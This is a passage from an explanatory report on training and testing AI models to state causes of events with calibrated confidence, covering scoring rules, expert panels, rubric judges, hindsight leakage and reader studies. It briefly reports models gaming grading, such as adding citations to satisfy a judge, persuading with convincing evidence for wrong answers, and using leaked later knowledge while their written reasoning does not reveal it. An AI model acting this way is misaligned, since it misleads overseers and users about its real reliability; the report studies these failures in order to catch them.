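For a dispute such as the one over what caused the First World War, a developer could use the spread of expert opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 historians say that decisions in Berlin and Vienna mattered most. If the developer picks one historian at random and uses the Brier score to grade the model's prediction of whether that historian holds this view, the same algebra as before shows that the model scores best on average by answering 60%. This discourages both false certainty and an even split between two views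 that have unequal support.

That 60% is the share of historians who hold a view, though, not the chance that the view is true. A model trained on it could easily write "there is a 60% chance that Germany and Austria-Hungary were mainly to blame", which confuses opinion with probability and cause with blame. Experts can also share a mistake, and a panel drawn mostly from one country may share a national view. Small panels are also unreliable. If 60% of all historians held a view, the share in a random panel of 20 could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Expert opinion is therefore a good target for training a model to describe a disagreement, but a poor one for training it to decide who is right.

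Of the four substitutes, only a rubric works for almost any question. A judge, usually another model, lists each causal claim in an answer and checks whether the evidence supports it as strongly as the wording suggests. The judge doesn't need to know the true cause. In the phone-data study, for example, it could mark "the deadline kept you awake" as unsupported without knowing why the student had slept badly.

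Rubrics are also the easiest training target to exploit. A rubric that only deducts points for unsupported causal claims would give full marks to an answer that makes no causal claims. It should also give credit for causes that the evidence supports, and deduct points for hedging them. Judges make mistakes too, and training will reinforce answers that exploit those mistakes. If a judge accepts any claim with a citation beside it, the model will learn to add citations, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to offer convincing evidence for wrong answers. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the highest-scoring answers throughout training to catch such tricks when they first appear.

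### Hedging as a habit

All four substitutes can teach a model to hedge as a matter of style. If raters or judges prefer answers with "probably" in them, the model can add the word to every sentence without weighing the evidence.

Current models' hedges carry less information than they seem to. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated how consistent 13 models were, on average, when they used each hedge, then used those averages to predict a model's consistency in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on the same kind of task and by 0.26 on a different kind. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one task to another, but much of that agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from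 0.88 to 0.27, so whether the model hedged was a far more reliable sign of its consistency than which hedge it used.

A scoring rule discourages blanket hedging if the developer applies it to the confidence the words convey. Suppose a model is right about 70% of causes and says "70%" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.21. A second model is also right 70% of the time, but it says "95%" for half the causes and "45%" for the other half, and is right that often in each half. Its average score is better, at 0.15, because it separates strong cases from weak ones.

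Developers can train for this with paired cases. For example, one version of a case about a power cut includes the log showing that the substation failed first, and the other leaves it out. The model should state the cause plainly when it has the log and leave it open when it doesn't. If it writes "probably the substation" both times, it should lose points on both.

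## Testing a model's explanations

Even a carefully trained model can overstate causes, so someone has to test it on events that were not used in its training. A small team could build a useful test from six parts.

| Part | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | Wrong causes and misplaced confidence | Events that no inquiry will ever settle |
| Disputed cases | One-sided accounts and false balance | Mistakes the experts share |
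| Invented outcomes | Explanations that would fit any result | Wrong explanations that fit only the real result |
| Consistency | Answers that change with the asker | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Claim audit | Causes stated more strongly than the evidence allows | Causes the answer left out |
| Readers | Wording that leaves people surer than the model is | Errors in the model's own confidence |

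### Settled cases

The first part uses events that an inquiry has since explained. The team gives the model documents dated before the inquiry closed, asks how likely each candidate cause is, and compares the answer with the finding. With several candidates, the Brier score squares the gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the right cause, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares. It rewards honesty just as the single-answer version does, but runs from 0 to 2, and lower is still better. Suppose a power cut has three candidate causes and the first proves right:

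| Stated probabilities | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.14 |
| An even split | 0.67² + 0.33² + 0.33² | 0.67 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1² + 1² + 0² | 2.0 |

One case shows little, because even a good model will sometimes put 70% on the wrong cause. If the right probabilities for three possible causes are 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that gives them will average a Brier score of 0.46 over many cases, compared with 0.67 for an even split (lower is better). Luck can easily move the average by 0.3 over ten cases, which is more than the gap between those scores, but by only about 0.14 over fifty, so fifty cases is a sensible minimum.

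The candidates should always include "something else". When an inquiry names several causes that worked together, as after the Iberian power cut, the team should ask separately whether each one contributed.

Accident reports are a good source of test cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board's open database keeps factual information, analysis and probable cause in separate sections, according to *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023). A team can therefore show the model the factual information and withhold the analysis and probable cause. Bi and colleagues have published 412 cases built from official investigations.

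*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build test cases from documents that mix facts with conclusions. One AI agent rewrote each document without its conclusions, and another checked whether the remaining text still gave the answer away. The researchers built 988 cases this way. Experts approved 92% of a sample of 60, but the sample included no accident investigations. An AI judge then compared the models' lists of hypotheses and ranked three models above the hypotheses taken from the experts' documents. A high rank therefore reflects the judge's preference and doesn't show that a list contains the real cause.

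A model can also score well without reading the evidence. In Bi and colleagues' data, 123 of the 142 American aviation cases ended without a cause, while 110 of the 140 cases from four other safety boards ended with one. A rule that used only a case's source was right about whether to close it 83% of the time, averaged over the cases that should close and those that shouldn't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 82%. When Bi and colleagues scored each source separately, the rule fell to 50% but GPT-6 Sol still got 73%, so it was using the evidence. A team testing a model should always compare it with a simple rule like this.

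### How later knowledge leaks in

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training text mixes the original news with later articles about how markets reacted. A model may therefore already know the accepted explanation of an event in the test.

Telling the model to forget later events doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of their advantage on the older questions. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, more than 98% of it didn't refer to later events, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the problem.

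One comparison makes it unlikely that the older questions were simply easier. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

Even a faint memory of the answer can improve a model's score substantially. Suppose the evidence justifies a 40% chance for a cause that later proves right, which gives a single-answer Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the model halfway to certainty, it answers 70% and its score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result in general form.

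They also show that a common check for leakage, comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended, is unreliable. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even when every question was settled after their training data ended. The older questions were closer to the last months of that data, which models know more about. A better check compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, such as an earlier version of the same model.

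Later information can also reach a model through search. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to find pages published before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. When a model was given the pages that leaked the most, its Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.11.

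Filtering by the date of the facts on a page works much better than filtering by the date of the page. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in only 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter. But later knowledge can affect which old pages a search engine ranks highly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute near the top. A folder of documents saved at the time avoids both problems.

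The team's choice of test questions can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Similarly, if every case in a test has a known cause, "not known" is never right, so the team should include cases that investigators left open.

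Whoever picks the documents shouldn't know the finding. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a test on 181 medical cases, the first three rounds of evidence raised the probability of the right diagnosis by 30 percentage points when chosen with hindsight and by 7.5 points when chosen without it.

The safest test cases use findings published after the model's release, since the stated end of its training data is only a rough guide. A model released in January 2026 can't have been trained on the European panel's conclusions about the Iberian power cut, but it may well have been trained on the Spanish government's June 2025 report, which already blamed high voltage. Such cases are scarce, and each new model makes some of them unusable, so the team has to keep adding more.

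Models trained only on old text offer another way round the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including Ranke-4B, which has versions with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models with fixed cutoffs. Researchers could give a model from 1913 the newspapers of July 1914, and its training data would contain nothing about the world war that followed. These models are small, so they are more useful for comparison than as a substitute for testing the assistant itself.

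### Disputed cases

No inquiry will settle how much each government's decisions contributed to the First World War, so the second part compares the model with a panel of experts. Suppose 50% of the panel favour one explanation, 30% a second and 20% a third, while the model gives them weights of 90%, 5% and 5%. The distance between the two is half the sum of the differences, (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.40, on a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 1 (no overlap).

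That is a large distance. A model that exactly matched the views of all historians would typically be about 0.12 away from a random panel of 20, by chance. But different errors can produce the same distance. The first model gives the highest probability to the explanation most of the panel favoured, but that probability is far too high. A model that gave 10%, 70% and 20% would also be 0.4 away, because it gave the highest probability to a different explanation.

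The panel may be biased. Suppose 15 of its 20 members trained in one country, and 12 of those 15 favour the first explanation, compared with 1 of the other 5. Overall support is 65%, but it drops to 50% if the two groups get equal weight. Neither figure is clearly right, and the second would move by 10 points if one of the five changed their mind. The team should recruit more people from the smaller group and, until it has them, publish the two groups' results separately. If the probability the model gives the first explanation falls between the groups' 20% and 80%, the panel can't show that the model is wrong. Members should also give the evidence for their views before they see the model's answer. The team should follow the documents if they contradict the majority.

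*Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) is a useful example of an expert-marked test for markets. Professional analysts invented 82 plausible news events about real companies, then judged whether each contained new information, how much it should affect the company's value, and in which direction. They could accept a second answer in borderline cases, and a panel on disputed events could do the same. Because the events never happened, a web search was unlikely to reveal the answers. The best of 14 AI agents matched all three judgements in 52.4% of cases.

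This tests whether a model can tell what might move a share price, but not whether it can explain why a price moved. An assistant needs the first skill to give such explanations, since an article that repeats last month's forecast is a poor explanation for today's fall. It is unclear whether anyone has used the method described here to compare a model's explanation of a disputed event with a panel's.

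### Invented outcomes

The third part borrows Fischhoff's method of giving people false outcomes. For example, the team could give a model market reports from the evening of 4 November 2026. In some runs, the team would tell the model that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% the next day, in others that it rose 5.5%, and ask why. In the rest, the team would leave out the outcome and ask how likely each move was.

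The team then compares the model's confidence in its two explanations and counts how many facts it used as causes of both results. Some overlap is reasonable. Fischhoff's passage about the war in Nepal described real advantages on both sides, so a careful reader could find reasons for either victory. The model makes a mistake if it calls those reasons decisive when it had rated the two outcomes about equally likely before knowing the result.

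The events should be obscure or anonymous, because a model that can recall the real outcome may reject the false one. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show how the model explains events. Many models won't detect the false outcome, though. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier research in which models struggled to identify false assumptions and agreed with false health claims more often when users stated them more strongly.

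Models can argue for unlikely causes. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models explain everyday events using each of two possible causes. In one explanation, a balloon expanded because somebody had pricked it: air escaped, the pressure inside fell, and the outside air made the balloon expand. Each step leads to the next, so checking for logical consistency didn't help much. Simplicity, the plausibility of each step and a lack of hedging were better signs of the right cause. A score that combined all the criteria identified the right cause up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

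A simpler check is to move an explanation from one event to another and see if it fits just as well, as with the article about Ethereum that Yu and colleagues' model used for both rises and falls. In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this check on 937 news events. Six models drew diagrams of how each event would affect 20 market indicators, and another model used the diagrams to forecast prices. The diagrams generally made the forecasts slightly worse. The clearest exception was Llama-3.3-70B, whose diagrams reduced the average error more than scrambled diagrams or ones drawn for a different event. Several models reused the same explanations for different events.

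Researchers have also tested models for hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) checks whether telling a model the true value of something shifts its answer towards that value. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which the outcome changed how models judged clinical timelines. But nobody appears to have asked models to explain the opposite outcome of a real war, market fall or power cut.

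### Consistency

In the fourth part, the team asks the same question in several wordings, in the languages of the countries involved, and with different political slants. For the November market fall, the team could ask "Why did the Democrats crash the market?" and "Why did investors panic over nothing?" alongside a neutral version. As long as the versions keep the same contrast, the model should give the same causes with the same weights.

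A model's answers also vary when the question stays the same, so the team should first ask each version of the question many times. Suppose the elections are named as the trigger in 14 of 20 answers to one wording and 9 of 20 to another. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 70 to 45 out of 100 almost certainly wouldn't be.

AI companies' published rules are a good source of test questions. For *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 prompts for each statement in rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then had AI judges mark whether 16 models' answers followed the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in 84% of its answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's in 64%. Both models are now old, and the results depended heavily on how a rule was worded. To test OpenAI's 2025 rule that a user's phrasing shouldn't change the facts,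 a team could write pairs of prompts that differ only in slant.

Existing cross-language tests, such as those on inventors and Romanian history, mostly cover facts. They don't show whether a model gives causes different weights in different languages.

### Claim audit

The fifth part takes an answer apart. For each causal claim, a marker records how strongly the answer states it and what evidence supports it, much as the judge did in the phone-data study. Suppose a model explains why a bakery closed:

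| Claim | Strength | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new supermarket put it out of business | Fact | The supermarket opened three months earlier | Too strong |
| A rent rise added to its losses | Fact | The lease and the accounts | Fair |
| The owner may have wanted to retire | Possibility | Her remark to a local newspaper | Fair |

Only one claim in three is too strong, but it is the one most readers will remember. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, show how to weight claims by their influence. They split a model's reasoning about a forecast into single claims, then reran the forecast with different combinations of claims to measure how much each one changed it. They used this to measure how much a forecast depended on leaked information, but an auditor could use the same method for unsupported causes. If the claim about the supermarket accounts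 for 70% of the change in a reader's view of the closure, the answer is 70% overstated, rather than the 33% found by counting each claim equally.

People should check how an AI marker grades the strength of claims. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret probability words differently from people. Asking the models to explain their interpretations made those interpretations more consistent but no closer to people's.

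Bi and colleagues found that only 56% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's causal claims cited evidence that the model had read and that supported the claim. But when they trained a model with a reward that always included marks for this kind of support, it soon closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. An audit, like a training rubric, therefore has to mark down answers that leave out a well-supported cause.

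### Whether AI judges mark down doubt

A small team can't read thousands of answers, so it will probably use an AI judge for much of the marking. The judge may favor confident answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even though this didn't affect whether the answers were correct. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone among the known biases of AI judges and says that telling them to reward appropriate hedging only partly corrects it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges had several.

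Dalal and colleagues' score also counts hedging as a sign of a weak explanation. This may help show which of two explanations a model treats as more plausible, but using the score to grade explanations would penalize honest expressions of doubt.

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and none of it is about why a complex event happened. A judge's instructions also seem to matter. Bi and colleagues' judge, GPT-6 Sol, used a checklist that included whether an answer overstated its evidence. The judge gave their small trained model a slightly higher overall score than Gemini, 0.58 compared with 0.55, although Gemini found the right cause much more often. So a judge doesn't have to favour confidence. But judges can differ widely in how strict they are. GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55%.

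The team can measure a judge's bias directly by taking fifty answers that should express some doubt, writing a plain and a hedged version of each with the same facts, and having both people and the judge score them. If people score the hedged versions higher and the judge scores the plain ones higher, the judge is penalising doubt. The team should repeat the test with settled facts, where the plain versions should score higher. If the judge compares two answers side by side, the team should show it each pair in both orders, as in Zhong and colleagues' test.

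The way El Lahib and colleagues checked their judge is a good example of how to do the human marking. Two people marked 134 documents, with at least 19 at each level of the scale, then reviewed each other's marks and settled their disagreements. The judge gave the same mark as the people 76% of the time, and most of its other marks were one level away.

A judge should also decide how well the evidence supports an answer before it sees the official finding. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five small models judged items with false labels attached, then saw the true labels. With ordinary prompts, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, which suggests they were largely following the labels.

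Once the team knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the results. Suppose the judge fails 80% of poor answers and 20% of good ones. If it fails 38% of a model's answers, the true share of poor answers is (38 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 30%.

Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using the same correction for two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose a second model gives only 20% poor answers but hedges more, and the judge wrongly fails 35% of its good answers because of the hedging. The judge then fails 44% of the model's answers overall. The first model's correction lowers this only to 40%, which makes the better model look worse. To avoid this, people should check a sample of each model's answers.

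### Readers

The last part measures what people believe after reading an answer. The team randomly assigns people to read one version of the answer or none, then asks how likely they think each cause is. Suppose the model gives three causes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but its readers' estimates average 88%, 8% and 4%. The distance is 0.18 by the measure used for the expert panel, and the wording has made readers too sure of the first cause. If individual estimates typically vary by 25 points around the average, 100 people per version are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between versions.

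The answers from people who read nothing show what the others probably believed beforehand, which matters for a war or an election that many already have views on. The team could also ask everyone again a week later, because people may remember the cause but forget that it was only probable.

It isn't clear whether anyone has measured what people believe about the cause of a war or a market fall after reading an AI's explanation. Paying readers is likely to be expensive, so the team can save this part for answers that have passed the other five, since an answer that names the wrong cause needs fixing no matter how people interpret it.
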